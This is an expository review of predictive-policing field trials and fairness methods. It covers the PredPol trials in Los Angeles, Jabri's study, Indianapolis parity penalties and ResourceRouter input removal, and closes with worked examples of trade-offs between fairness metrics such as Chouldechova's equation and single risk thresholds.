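Patrols could not prevent crimes in any of the four simulations. In a real city, a successful patrol might reduce reports from a box, and the software would then move the officer elsewhere. Akpinar and colleagues warn that this could take patrols away from the neighbourhoods where they work best.

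The simulated officers also did not stop, search or arrest anyone. Researchers can use a simulation to count the flags that a neighbourhood should not have received, but to estimate how many innocent people police would stop because of those flags, they would need to know how officers behave there. Semsar and colleagues note that officers who enter a predicted hot spot tend to be more vigilant and may judge what they see differently. Their model left this out, so officers were as likely to notice a crime in a flagged neighbourhood as anywhere else.

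## Field experiments and arrest records

Arrests that result from a forecast are hard to identify. When The Markup asked departments whether PredPol's predictions had led to arrests, the few that answered either could not recall or said there had been none. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers said nobody tells its members when the software leads to charges. The Markup found no strong correlation between the predictions and the arrest records it obtained. Experiments partly avoid this problem because researchers know which boxes officers had on their maps and can compare those days or places with others.

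### The Los Angeles trial

Between November 2011 and January 2013, patrol officers in three Los Angeles police divisions received a daily map of 20 boxes. The algorithm behind PredPol chose the boxes on some days, and a crime analyst chose them on others, using all the technology and intelligence available to the division. Researchers picked each day's map at random, and officers did not know that there were two kinds. Both kinds targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

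Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) reported in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* that, at the average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4 percent with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5 percent with the analysts' maps. The estimates were too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better.

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) compared arrests by race over 510 days of the trial. They disclosed that Brantingham and Mohler were co-founders and directors of PredPol.

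Adjusted for the smaller number of algorithm days in North Hollywood, the totals were 5,470 arrests of Black, Latino and white people with the analysts' maps and 5,325 with the algorithm's. Black people accounted for 41 percent of these arrests under both kinds of map, Latino people for 45 percent with the analysts' maps and 46 percent with the algorithm's, and white people for 14 and 13 percent. If the choice of map had no effect on the racial mix, gaps at least this large would still occur by chance about 70 percent of the time. The one gap that stands out is in Southwest, where police arrested 110 white people on analyst days and 73 on algorithm days, but it could be due to chance because there are nine such pairs to compare.

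Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled with the algorithm's maps.

| Division | Who chose the boxes | Black arrests | Latino arrests | White arrests | Arrests per 100 reported crimes in the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | Analyst | 2 | 23 | 8 | 14.9 |
| Foothill | Algorithm | 9 | 37 | 15 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | Analyst | 9 | 19 | 6 | 7.0 |
| North Hollywood | Algorithm | 15 | 31 | 11 | 5.6 |
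| Southwest | Analyst | 71 | 25 | 6 | 10.3 |
| Southwest | Algorithm | 158 | 44 | 6 | 10.7 |

Here too the researchers found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests, but they had far fewer arrests to compare. Black people made up 49 percent of those arrested in the analysts' boxes and 56 percent in the algorithm's. A rough calculation from the pooled figures suggests that the true Black share in the algorithm's boxes could be between 2 percentage points lower and 17 points higher than in the analysts'. Of the 157 additional arrests in the algorithm's boxes, 100 were of Black people.

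Since total arrests did not rise, the algorithm seems mainly to have changed where police made them. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase in arrests inside the boxes to the algorithm's accuracy, because more crime took place in the boxes it chose. They treat predictive policing as fair if the same percentage of crimes leads to an arrest under both kinds of map. By that standard, the algorithm did about as well as the analysts in two divisions, and in Foothill it led to fewer arrests per crime. Their standard resembles the crime benchmark, with arrests in place of patrols, but they did not calculate arrests per crime separately for each race.

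The trial compares software with human analysts, so it could miss unfairness that both share. Suppose an analyst and an algorithm each put 16 of their 20 boxes in a division's Black neighbourhoods, where half of its residents live. The trial would probably find little difference in arrests by race between the analyst's days and the algorithm's. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the arrests were biased. They did not report who lived in the boxes, which a test of demographic parity would require, or compare how often the forecasts were wrong in Black, Latino and white neighbourhoods.

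Arrests are also a small part of what patrols do. The Los Angeles police have about 1.5 million contacts with the public each year, and fewer than 2 percent end in an arrest. The researchers had no data on stops and searches, but thought it unlikely that these had increased when arrests had not. Semsar and colleagues point out that the researchers also did not examine where police would end up after years of using the software.

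### The same boxes with and without directed patrols

A city that already sends officers to hot spots may want to know whether software would choose those spots less fairly than its analysts do. Residents may care more about what happens once their street is on the list. Jabri (2023) studied the second question in *Algorithmic Policing*, first released in 2021, which covers an unnamed US jurisdiction of more than a million people where police received 24 PredPol boxes per district each shift.

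On 20 November 2019, the police added burglaries of homes and businesses to the crimes that the software forecast, which changed the boxes on the list. PredPol kept calculating the old list but no longer sent it to officers. Jabri could therefore compare boxes on the old list before the change, when officers were told to visit them, with boxes on it afterwards, when officers no longer received many of them. She adjusted for each box's recent crime and long-run average, and for changes in the district over time.

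When officers received a box, serious crime there fell by about 2.9 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, or roughly 30 percent. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval running from almost no effect to twice that reduction. Jabri also found a drop in crime across the box and its eight neighbors combined, so the crime had probably not just moved next door. A second method, comparing boxes just above and below the cutoff for the list, gave a larger reduction of 5.0 incidents.

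Jabri then compared the change in arrests for each race with the number she estimated police would have made anyway. The p-value in the table is the probability of a gap at least this large if the patrols had changed arrests of both groups by the same proportion.

| Arrests per 1,000 boxes per shift | Black, without the patrols | Change for Black people | White, without the patrols | Change for white people | p-value |
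|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious violent crime, in the box | 0.99 | −0.08 | 0.41 | −0.34 | 0.085 |
| Serious violent crime, in the box and its neighbours | 1.95 | +0.47 | 0.94 | −0.64 | 0.019 |
| Serious property crime, in the box | 1.27 | −0.89 | 0.55 | −0.55 | 0.639 |

The racial gap in arrests for violent crime widened mainly because police arrested fewer white people. The changes in arrests of Black people were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Jabri considers the pattern consistent with racially disproportionate enforcement. It could also have arisen because patrols deterred white offenders more than Black ones, and arrest records alone are not enough to tell the two explanations apart. The property-crime estimates imply that arrests of white people fell to zero, which shows how few arrests these figures are based on.

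Jabri's results for traffic incidents are better evidence of unequal enforcement, because officers have more discretion over whom to pull over. Arrests of Black people in these incidents appeared to rise, while arrests of white and Hispanic people showed no clear change. The difference between Black and white people was statistically significant (p = 0.047), but the rise itself was only marginally significant. Jabri did not measure how often each group broke traffic laws.

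These findings are consistent with the Los Angeles trial. An algorithm's boxes may lead to the same racial mix of arrests as an analyst's, even if patrolling either set widens the racial gap in arrests. Jabri compared similar forecasts and varied whether officers received them, so the disparity she found came from what happened on patrol. Einarsson and colleagues cite her study as an example of the conflict between fairness and accuracy, but a more accurate forecast would not necessarily reduce that disparity.

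Jabri's results also complicate the simulated feedback loops. Serious crime fell in the boxes that officers received, but calls about gunfire increased. Jabri took the increase as a sign that officers were present, since the police did not track their cars. The software used both types of crime in new forecasts, so the same patrol could lower a box's ranking by reducing serious crime and raise it by increasing gunfire calls.

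### Trials in Pittsburgh, Philadelphia and Shreveport

Researchers in Pittsburgh split each of the city's six police zones in half and forecast hot spots of serious violence in both halves every week. Officers received the forecasts for only one half, and the halves swapped roles each week. According to *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, over 12 months the hot spots disclosed to officers had 24 fewer serious violent crimes than the undisclosed ones, a reduction of 25 percent. They also had 25 fewer Black and other non-white victims, a reduction of 40 percent. In temporary hot spots, the drop of about a third amounted to only five crimes. Foot patrols had a significant effect, but car patrols did not.

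Over the year, officers made more than 24,000 visits to these hot spots. Police analysts counted four arrests during the visits or in the half hour after them. Two were for minor drug offences, and two followed calls about domestic disturbances. The department's policy against zero-tolerance enforcement probably explains why there were so few. The analysts did not count stops or searches.

The hidden hot spots could also have been used to test precision by race, because officers rarely made proactive patrols there, but the researchers reported no such comparison. There were 1,872 hidden boxes, counting each one once for every week it was flagged, and about 95 serious violent crimes occurred in them, so at most 5 percent of those forecasts were correct. If half of the boxes were in Black neighbourhoods and half in white ones, a comparison could reliably have detected only a wide gap, such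 as 3.5 percent against 6.5 percent.

*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) tested HunchLab, which later became ResourceRouter. The researchers randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups. Officers in the first group heard about the boxes HunchLab flagged at roll-call. The second group also had a marked car dedicated to the boxes, and the third had an unmarked one. The fourth group had no access to the forecasts.

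Over three months in 2015, property crime in and around the boxes patrolled by marked cars was 31 percent lower than in the districts without forecasts. Einarsson and colleagues quote the Philadelphia researchers' phrase "substantial benefits" but do not mention that the result was not statistically significant. The result is compatible with anything from 73 percent less property crime to 78 percent more. In a second three-month test, none of the patrols clearly reduced violent crime.

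Ratcliffe and colleagues also published figures that let readers calculate false-negative rates by district. Even counting the boxes next to the flagged ones, the software missed between 81 and 91 percent of recorded property crimes in each of the five districts without access to the forecasts, a spread small enough to be due to chance. At the police department's request, the researchers withheld the districts' names, so readers cannot compare these rates with the districts' racial makeup.

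In Shreveport's 2012 trial, three districts received maps of forecast property crime and three received maps of recent property crime. RAND, which evaluated the trial, says both groups used overtime pay for special operations. The forecasts produced no detectable additional reduction in crime. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*, the small number of districts and the low, variable crime counts made a real effect hard to detect.

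Officers in Shreveport took a different approach from those in Pittsburgh. Sunlight Foundation's *The benefits of data in criminal justice* (2015) quotes a passage that describes an emphasis on gathering intelligence by "leveraging low-level offenders and offenses". An auditor who counts patrols would record this the same way as an officer talking with shopkeepers.

In Los Angeles, Pittsburgh, Philadelphia and the jurisdiction that Jabri studied, every district or zone received a fixed number of boxes. Software could choose streets within a district but could not move patrols from a white district to a Black one. These studies therefore provide little evidence about the racial disparities that could arise when software ranks locations across a whole city on one list.

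The R Street Institute's July 2026 overview cites no trial from 2025 or 2026. It mentions a 2024 review that screened 161 studies of place-based forecasting and found only six randomised field studies that accounted for crime moving elsewhere.

### Who gains and who pays

Trials of patrol boxes involve too few killings and arrests to show reliably how the benefits and harms differ by race. Stronger evidence comes from cities that hired more police. *Police Force Size and Civilian Race* (Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) estimates that each additional officer prevents about 0.1 homicides a year. Relative to population, the reduction was twice as large for Black victims as for white victims. Larger forces also made fewer arrests for serious crimes, and the reduction was larger for crimes with Black suspects. But they made more arrests for low-level offences, disproportionately of Black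 people.

Barnard College's *Prof. Morgan Williams Jr. Publishes New Research* reports estimates for 242 cities between 1981 and 2018. Cities prevented one homicide a year for every 10 to 17 officers they hired, and each of those officers made 7 to 22 additional low-level arrests. Together these ranges imply 70 to about 370 additional arrests for each life saved. Weighing those arrests against the lives saved requires a moral judgment that cannot be derived from the estimates.

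The Washington Examiner's *Large police forces decrease homicides in black cities but increase low-level arrests* reports that about 60 percent of people arrested for low-level offences were white, but that Black people had 70 percent more arrests per capita.

In an earlier version of the paper, Chalfin and colleagues also noted that cities with large Black populations did not share equally in the benefits of hiring police. Police departments usually use forecasts to move existing officers rather than to add new ones, so the places that lose patrols may lose some protection.

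Person-based forecasting can do harm without any measurable benefit. The R Street Institute reports that RAND evaluated the first version of Chicago's list and found that people on it were more likely to be arrested but no less likely to be shot.

Other harms of policing never appear in arrest records. Under Operation Impact, the New York police increased their presence in selected hot spots. The Markup cites a 2019 study in the *American Sociological Review* that found the increase lowered the school performance of Black boys from those neighbourhoods. It also cites a study from the same year in which boys whom police had stopped more often were more likely to report delinquent behaviour 6, 12 and 18 months later. The second finding is harder to interpret, because police may stop boys who are already getting into trouble.

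A boy who lives near a box that the forecast flags may encounter the extra officers whether or not the predicted crime occurs. Black boys could therefore bear most of the harm from these encounters even if the forecast had equal error rates for every group. Counting patrols per resident would at least show who was exposed to that harm.

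## Forecasting software altered to reduce racial disparity

To make patrols reach racial groups equally, engineers can change the software's training goal or the data it learns from. Two of PredPol's founders tried a new goal in 2018, and SoundThinking later tried removing data. Alikhademi, Drobina and colleagues note in *A review of predictive policing from the perspective of fairness* that leaving out race, as PredPol did, still leaves other inputs that vary with it.

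### A penalty for unequal patrols

The 2018 study, by Mohler, Raje and colleagues, in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, started from the self-exciting model. In their version, a box's background rate depends on its average past crime and on how many white, Black and Latino people live in the area. Normally, a computer chooses the parameters of such a model by maximising the log-likelihood, which measures how well the model fits past crimes:

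L = Σ log λ(tᵢ) − Σ ∫ λ(t) dt

The first sum runs over all recorded crimes and is high if the model predicted a lot of crime at the places and times where they happened. The second part adds up the crime the model predicted in every box over the whole period, so a model cannot score well just by predicting a lot of crime everywhere.

For each racial group m, the researchers then calculated pₘ, the share of the group's residents who live in a flagged box on an average day. They squared the difference in p between each pair of groups and summed the squares to get F. The altered model maximises L − χF, where χ sets the weight of the penalty for unequal patrols relative to fit.

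Suppose that one racial group in the invented city lives in North and another in South, spread evenly over the boxes. The flags cover 8 percent of North's residents and 2 percent of South's, so F is (0.08 − 0.02)², or 0.0036. With χ at 1,000, the penalty is 3.6. Moving five flags from North to South cuts it to 1.6, so the model will make that move if L drops by no more than 2. Moving another five cuts the penalty by 1.2, and moving the final five, which makes the districts equal, cuts it by only 0.4. A moderate penalty therefore reduces a large disparity without removing it, while a very high one pushes patrols close to parity almost regardless of how much accuracy is lost.

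The penalty is hard to optimise because small changes in the parameters usually leave the list of flagged boxes unchanged, but occasionally one box displaces another and F jumps. The researchers used a search method that can handle these jumps but may not find the best solution. A better search might reach parity with less loss of accuracy.

F also counts only residents, so a list of boxes where nobody lives would have an F of zero.

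### Results in Indianapolis

Mohler and colleagues trained the model on crimes recorded in Indianapolis in 2012 and tested it on crimes from 2013. For each of four types of crime, it flagged 50 boxes a day, each 300 metres on a side. They tested only no penalty and a penalty of χ = 100 million, so the study does not show how much a moderate penalty would reduce accuracy.

Without the penalty, Black residents would have received 1.5 to 2.5 times as much patrol per person as white residents, and Latino residents 2 to 4 times as much, depending on the crime. With the penalty, patrol levels were close to equal for robbery and car theft. For aggravated assault and burglary, they were still 20 to 35 percent higher for Black and Latino residents. The flagged boxes moved towards downtown and mostly white areas in the north and south of the city.

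The Markup later described the unpenalised figures as what residents would have experienced if Indianapolis had used PredPol. That is only approximately right, because the unpenalised model also used the number of residents of each race, which PredPol's product did not use.

The researchers measured accuracy as the ratio of crimes in the flagged boxes to crimes expected in an equal area chosen at random. This ratio was 30 to 250 percent higher without the penalty, so the flagged boxes contained 23 to 71 percent fewer crimes when the penalty was applied to equalise patrols.

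The penalised model still found at least six times as many crimes as random boxes would have. Mohler and colleagues suggest that this may be better than human analysts, who found less than three times as many in the Los Angeles trial. But those analysts chose boxes within a single police division. Boxes chosen from a whole city can do better against random ones simply because the city has more quiet areas to avoid, so the comparison is weak evidence of how analysts would have done in Indianapolis.

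How much the lost accuracy matters depends on why the records show more crime in Black and Latino neighbourhoods. If biased arrests caused the difference, some of that accuracy only reflected the bias. If more people there were victims of crime, the penalty would take patrols away from them. Mohler and colleagues left this question open, but all four crimes in their test have victims who can report them, so uneven reporting is a likelier source of bias than arrests.

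### Why PredPol did not adopt the penalty

MacDonald, PredPol's chief executive, rejected the altered algorithm because neighbourhoods with many victims might lose protection, a risk the researchers had raised themselves. The Indianapolis results partly support him, since the boxes selected by the altered algorithm contained fewer recorded crimes, but the researchers did not report which neighbourhoods lost patrols or who the victims there were.

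MacDonald's reason also applies better to the extreme penalty in the study than to a mild one. PredPol could have offered its customers a setting that reduced the disparity by, for example, a third, and let each city decide whether the lost accuracy was worth it. The company did not send the study to its police clients. MacDonald said the study was academic work done independently of PredPol, although two of the company's founders had taken part.

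Adopting the penalty would also have required PredPol to give the software data on race. The company had advertised the absence of such data as a safeguard for civil rights.

### Removing inputs that correlate with race

SoundThinking's ResourceRouter uses about 150 inputs, and Einarsson and colleagues tried to remove the ones most closely tied to race. For each input, they calculated its share of the model's predictive power, called gain, and its correlation with the racial makeup of the area. In separate runs, they measured racial makeup as the share of residents who were Black, Hispanic, white or non-white.

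After an initial cut, they combined gain (G) and correlation (c) into a score:

score = [log(2 + 10Gc + 20Gc³) − 0.69] / 2

They removed every input whose score exceeded a chosen tolerance, retrained the model and recalculated the scores. Retraining matters because inputs overlap. A model that loses the poverty rate may rely more on the share of rented homes, whose score can then exceed the tolerance. The process stopped when no input exceeded the tolerance, when accuracy had fallen by more than 10 percent, or after five rounds.

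At the strictest tolerance, 0.05, an input with a correlation of 0.6 was removed if it supplied more than about 2 percent of the gain. At the loosest, 0.3, it could supply almost 16 percent and stay. Inputs with little gain can stay even if they correlate strongly with race, and a model with 150 inputs may have many of these. The initial cut may have been meant to remove them, but the paper describes it inconsistently. In one place the cut removes correlated inputs with low gain, and in another it removes correlated inputs with a gain above 0.1.

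The researchers could instead have adjusted each input to remove the part that race predicts. They left the remaining inputs unchanged so that police and the public could see what was driving the forecasts.

The researchers trained 2,804 models for four unnamed police agencies in different regions of the United States. Of 872 starting models, 322 still had inputs over the tolerance after the initial cut, and 114 of those went through all five rounds. They considered five rounds sufficient because so few of the 2,804 runs got that far. But the 114 are 35 percent of the models that still had inputs to remove, and some may have needed a sixth round.

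One result suggests a flaw in the scoring. For gunfire in Agency B, runs based on the non-white share of residents needed up to five rounds of removals, while runs based on the white share needed none after the initial cut. One share falls almost exactly as the other rises, so the two should have led to similar removals. The most likely explanation is that the formula treated a strong negative correlation as harmless.

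### Accuracy after the removals

Einarsson and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen box and shift with a crime above one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table gives some of the averages at the strictest tolerance. The last column covers only the runs that reached a fifth round.

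| Agency and crime | Racial measure | AUC with all inputs | AUC after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, gunfire | Hispanic share | 0.723 | 0.719 |
| B, gunfire | Black share | 0.828 | 0.827 |
| C, violent crime | Black share | 0.869 | 0.870 |
| D, burglary | Hispanic share | 0.842 | 0.836 |
| D, car theft | Hispanic share | 0.866 | 0.871 |

According to the first sentence of the results section, removing the inputs "did significantly degrade the performance of the model." The word "not" is almost certainly missing, because the next sentence reports no significant change in any of the four cities, and the figures are consistent with that.

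These small changes in AUC do not show that the technique loses less accuracy than the Indianapolis penalty. Mohler and colleagues counted crimes in the flagged boxes, while AUC covers the whole ranking, most of which patrols will never use. In the invented city, AUC would be an average over 47,500 pairs, each with one box that had a crime and one that did not. If five of the 20 correctly flagged boxes fell 50 places in the ranking, AUC would drop by only about 0.005, but the flagged boxes would contain a quarter fewer crimes.

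### Whether the patrols moved

The larger problem is that Einarsson and colleagues never measured the racial makeup of the flagged boxes. Demographic parity was their own standard, and they had the forecasts and census data needed to test it. They could have compared that makeup before and after removing the inputs, much as The Markup did for PredPol. Instead they reported which inputs they removed and how accurate the model remained.

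They partly concede the point. They write that the model might still be sending patrols to the same places, with the same racial disparity, which could explain why its accuracy held up. Calls to the police, for example, might carry the same information as the inputs they removed. They leave strict parity to future work.

Their supplementary data make this explanation plausible. Across the different models, they found 212 cases in which an input's correlation with race exceeded 0.5. Most involved census figures or features of the map, such as the distance to a motorway. In 18 cases the input was the row or column of the grid, since a box's position in a segregated city indicates who lives there. Only two cases involved the history of crime in or around a box. The model therefore kept almost all its information about where crime had been recorded. If those records led it to put 40 of 50 flags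 in North, it could still do so without the poverty rate.

The researchers had also added inputs for the experiment so that the technique would have more to remove. Nine of the 19 census inputs they tested, including the poverty rate, were not in the version of ResourceRouter that police were using. Removing these nine shows that the procedure can find inputs that correlate with race, but it takes nothing out of the version in use. It also makes the accuracy results look better, because a model loses little accuracy when an input that duplicates others is removed.

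Einarsson and colleagues argue against removing crime records just because they correlate with race, if those records are the best available evidence of where crime happens. This position is reasonable, but it means choosing the crime benchmark over parity wherever the two conflict.

### Later methods

Wu and Frias-Martinez tested a parity penalty, borrowed from a 2019 model of demand for new transport services, as an alternative to their correction for unreported crime. It penalises differences between racial groups in predicted crimes per resident, rather than in the number of residents in flagged areas. Predicted crimes change smoothly during training, which avoids the jumps that complicated the Indianapolis study.

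The penalty narrowed racial gaps in 58 percent of comparisons for property crime and 71 percent for violent crime. These figures combine measures based on demographic parity, error rates and a crime benchmark. The table shows the penalty's effect on accuracy, measured by the F1 score.

| City | Property crime, no penalty | Property crime, with penalty | Violent crime, no penalty | Violent crime, with penalty |
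|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.576 | 0.575 | 0.201 | 0.090 |
| Baltimore | 0.405 | 0.403 | 0.410 | 0.372 |
| Chicago | 0.362 | 0.315 | 0.286 | 0.199 |
| Minneapolis | 0.543 | 0.538 | 0.331 | 0.213 |

The penalty barely lowered scores for property crime forecasts outside Chicago, but it cut Austin's score for violent crime by more than half. A city could therefore reasonably use the penalty when forecasting theft but not when forecasting robbery.

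Other researchers have tried to equalise the service that residents receive. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Joint Police Patrol and Dispatch* (2024) describes software that learns by trial and error where to patrol and which officer to send to a call. In one simulation, incidents were ten times as likely in a small area as in a larger one. Changing the weight given to delays in each area cut the gap in average response time from 3.66 to 2.75 time steps. The gap narrowed mostly because responses in the smaller area slowed from 8.1 steps to 9.0, while those in the larger area barely changed, from 11.8 to 11.7.

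Semsar and colleagues describe a method called PropFair. In a simulation, it divided ten officers between two neighbourhoods with crime rates of 0.3 and 0.7, and sent about 4.5 of them to the one with less crime. An equal split would have sent five there, and a split in proportion to crime would have sent three.

Software that achieves parity at launch may not keep it. *FairSense* gives the example of a lender that approves loans at equal rates for two groups. If one group defaults more often, its members' credit scores fall, and a gap in approvals opens later. The Indianapolis test could not detect a similar drift in patrols, because the simulated patrols had no effect on the crimes recorded in 2013.

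None of these methods directly equalises error rates between racial groups. An engineer could try this by redefining pₘ in the Indianapolis penalty as the share of crimes against group m that the flagged boxes missed, although the software would have to learn this from recorded crime. In the invented city, the forecast misses 60 percent of crimes in both districts, so the new penalty would be zero and would not cause the software to move any of North's 40 flags.

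## One city judged by several fairness measures

The parity penalty in the Indianapolis study spread patrols more evenly, but the flagged boxes then contained fewer recorded crimes. Whether that made the forecast fairer depends on the measure. With a small invented city, we can apply every measure to the same patrols by hand.

Districts A and B have 100 boxes each and equal populations. During one shift, the police record crime in 20 of A's boxes and 10 of B's, with at most one crime per box. The software flags 20 boxes in A and 10 in B. For now, we assume that the police hear about every crime and that patrols do not prevent any.

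| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, crime | 10 | 5 |
| Flagged, no crime | 10 | 5 |
| Not flagged, crime | 10 | 5 |
| Not flagged, no crime | 70 | 85 |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| False-negative rate | 50% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 12.5% | 5.6% |

As in North and South, the forecast meets the crime benchmark, and A and B have equal precision and equal false-negative rates. But the forecast fails demographic parity by two to one, and A's false-positive rate is more than double B's.

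### Why the rates cannot all be equal

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equation that links the base rate, precision and both error rates. Suppose a district has N boxes and a base rate of p, so that pN boxes have crime. The software catches all of these except the share it misses, which gives (1 − FNR) × pN hits, where FNR is the false-negative rate. If PPV is the precision, each hit comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms. At a precision of 50 percent, that is one false alarm per hit, and at 25 percent it is three. Dividing the false alarms by the (1 − p)N boxes without crime gives the false-positive rate, and N cancels out:

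FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For A, this is 0.2/0.8 × 0.5/0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. For B, it is 0.1/0.9 × 0.5/0.5 × 0.5, or 5.6 percent.

Precision and the false-negative rate are the same in both districts, so the whole gap in false-positive rates comes from p/(1 − p), the odds that a box has crime. These odds are 2.25 times as high in A. Any forecast that is equally precise in both districts and misses the same share of crimes must have a false-positive rate 2.25 times as high in A. Better software could lower the false-positive rate in both districts, but the ratio would stay the same unless it eliminated false alarms.

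A designer can equalise any two of the three rates. Each forecast in the next table has 30 flags and 15 hits. The false-positive rates in the last two rows differ slightly because flags come in whole numbers.

| Rates equalised | Flags (A, B) | Hits (A, B) | Precision (A, B) | False-negative rate (A, B) | False-positive rate (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and false negatives | 20, 10 | 10, 5 | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 12.5%, 5.6% |
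| Precision and false positives | 14, 16 | 7, 8 | 50%, 50% | 65%, 20% | 8.8%, 8.9% |
| False negatives and false positives | 17, 13 | 10, 5 | 59%, 38% | 50%, 50% | 8.8%, 8.9% |

Equalising precision and false positives would send more patrols to the district with half the crime. Equalised odds, which *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) compares with demographic parity, requires equalising both error rates. That would make a flag in B much less reliable than one in A. A vendor might not be able to build either forecast, because each requires different predictions, not just a different split of the same ones.

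The equation also explains much of the dispute over COMPAS. In ProPublica's data, the reoffending rate was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. With equal precision and equal false-negative rates, that difference alone would make the false-positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The ratio ProPublica measured was 1.9, mainly because the score missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders. Chouldechova also found a significant gap at a much stricter cutoff for higher risk than ProPublica's, which some critics argued was too low.

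A forecast that passes one audit may fail the next if crime rates change. According to *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026), a change in one group's base rate can break demographic parity and predictive parity even when the error rates stay the same. If crime in A fell to 10 boxes with the same error rates, the software would have 5 hits and about 11 false alarms there, and precision would drop from 50 to 31 percent.

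Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores that software calculates before it flags anything. They assumed the scores were calibrated, which means that in both districts crime occurs in 30 percent of the boxes with a score of 30 percent, and likewise for every other score. They asked whether boxes with crime could also have the same average score, x, in both districts, and boxes without crime the same average score, y.

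Let p be a district's base rate, the share of its boxes that have crime, and let x and y be the average scores of boxes with and without crime. Calibration makes the average score in a district equal to its base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p, or y = p(1 − x + y). If x and y are the same in both districts but p is 0.2 in one and 0.1 in the other, the equation holds for both only when y is 0 and x is 1. The software would have to predict perfectly, giving every box with crime a score of 100 percent and every other box a score of zero.

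### Moving five flags

Suppose the city now requires parity, with 15 flags in each district. The software drops its five least certain flags in A, two of which were correct, and adds five in B, one of which is correct.

| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 20 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Hits | 10 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Precision | 50% | 53% | 50% | 40% |
| False-negative rate | 50% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
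| False-positive rate | 12.5% | 8.8% | 5.6% | 10% |

Total hits fall from 15 to 14. Parity nearly closes the gap in false-positive rates, but the share of crimes missed is now 20 percentage points higher in the district with more crime. Mayson describes a similar result from real data on young offenders. When the criminologist Richard Berk altered an algorithm to predict rearrest for equal shares of Black and white juveniles, the false-positive rate was 4 percent for Black juveniles and 9 percent for white juveniles. The false-negative rate was 50 percent for Black juveniles and 40 percent for white juveniles.

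The 7 percent loss of hits is much smaller than the loss in Indianapolis. The size of the loss depends on which boxes are swapped. Here, the five boxes added in B had half as much crime as the five dropped in A. If the added boxes had been empty, the city would have lost two hits instead of one.

Chouldechova's paper also provides a way to measure the effect of false alarms. If a high score adds a fixed amount to a sentence, then among people who would not reoffend, the average addition differs between two groups by that amount multiplied by the gap in their false-positive rates. The same calculation works for patrols. If each flag brings three 15-minute visits, boxes without crime get an average of 5.6 minutes of patrol in A and 2.5 in B under the original forecast. With parity, they get 3.9 and 4.5 minutes.

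No plan for this city can satisfy both measures that Semsar and colleagues applied in Baltimore. Assigning fifteen patrols each to A and B would give B twice as many patrols per crime as A, while assigning patrols in proportion to crime would give A twice as many per resident as B.

### One threshold for every box

The five flags dropped in A had a 40 percent chance of being correct, and the five added in B had a 20 percent chance. If the boxes within each set of five were equally risky, the original forecast amounts to flagging every box in either district with at least a 30 percent chance of crime. To reach parity, the city would need a threshold above 40 percent in A and no higher than 20 percent in B.

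In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that a single risk threshold is often fairer because it treats equally risky people alike. The threshold should depend on costs and benefits. For example, if preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detaining someone, a judge should detain defendants whose risk is at least 50 percent.

Error rates can differ even when everyone faces the same threshold. The threshold sets how risky a box must be to get a flag, but an error rate depends on all the boxes above or below it. The rule flags a box with a 40 percent risk, yet that flag will be a false alarm six times out of ten. A has a higher false alarm rate because it has more boxes above the threshold, which produce more of these false alarms, and fewer quiet boxes to divide them by.

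Precision can differ for the same reason. Suppose the flagged boxes in one district all have a risk of 80 percent and those in another have a risk of 40 percent. Both sets are above the threshold, but precision is twice as high in the first district. In predictive policing, precision is usually called the hit rate, according to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025). An auditor who compared hit rates might wrongly conclude that the software required less evidence to flag boxes in the second district.

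Economists call this problem infra-marginality. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) studied 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that comparing success rates between groups could give misleading results in practice. Their alternative test estimates both the threshold for each group and the spread of risk within it.

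A false-positive rate can also fall without helping anyone. If the city extended A's boundary to take in 100 boxes of empty woodland, A's false-positive rate would drop from 12.5 to 5.6 percent, the same as B's, without any change in patrols. Corbett-Davies and Goel lowered the false-positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants by deliberately making the predictions for Black defendants less accurate. The AUC of those predictions fell from 0.76 to 0.57, which is barely better than guessing.

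They also calculated what equal rates would require in Broward County, where 21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants were rearrested for a violent offence. If the detention threshold started at 25 percent for everyone, equalizing false-positive rates would mean lowering it to 17 percent for one group and raising it to 31 percent for the other. Demographic parity would require almost the same change, to 16 and 31 percent. The paper gives the lower threshold to Black defendants, but this must be a mistake, because it then says that white defendants would face too strict a standard.

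A 2023 revision of the paper, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, mentions a 2019 Idaho bill that would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups. The bill never passed. Complying with it would generally have meant setting a separate threshold for each group.

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that such rules tend to harm everyone. They say judges would detain more low-risk white defendants and release more high-risk Black defendants, whose victims would mostly live in the same communities. This argument applies only partly to patrols, because the city has 30 of them and can only move them around. Under parity, A loses two hits and B gains one, which benefits B if patrols protect people, but A if they are mainly a burden.

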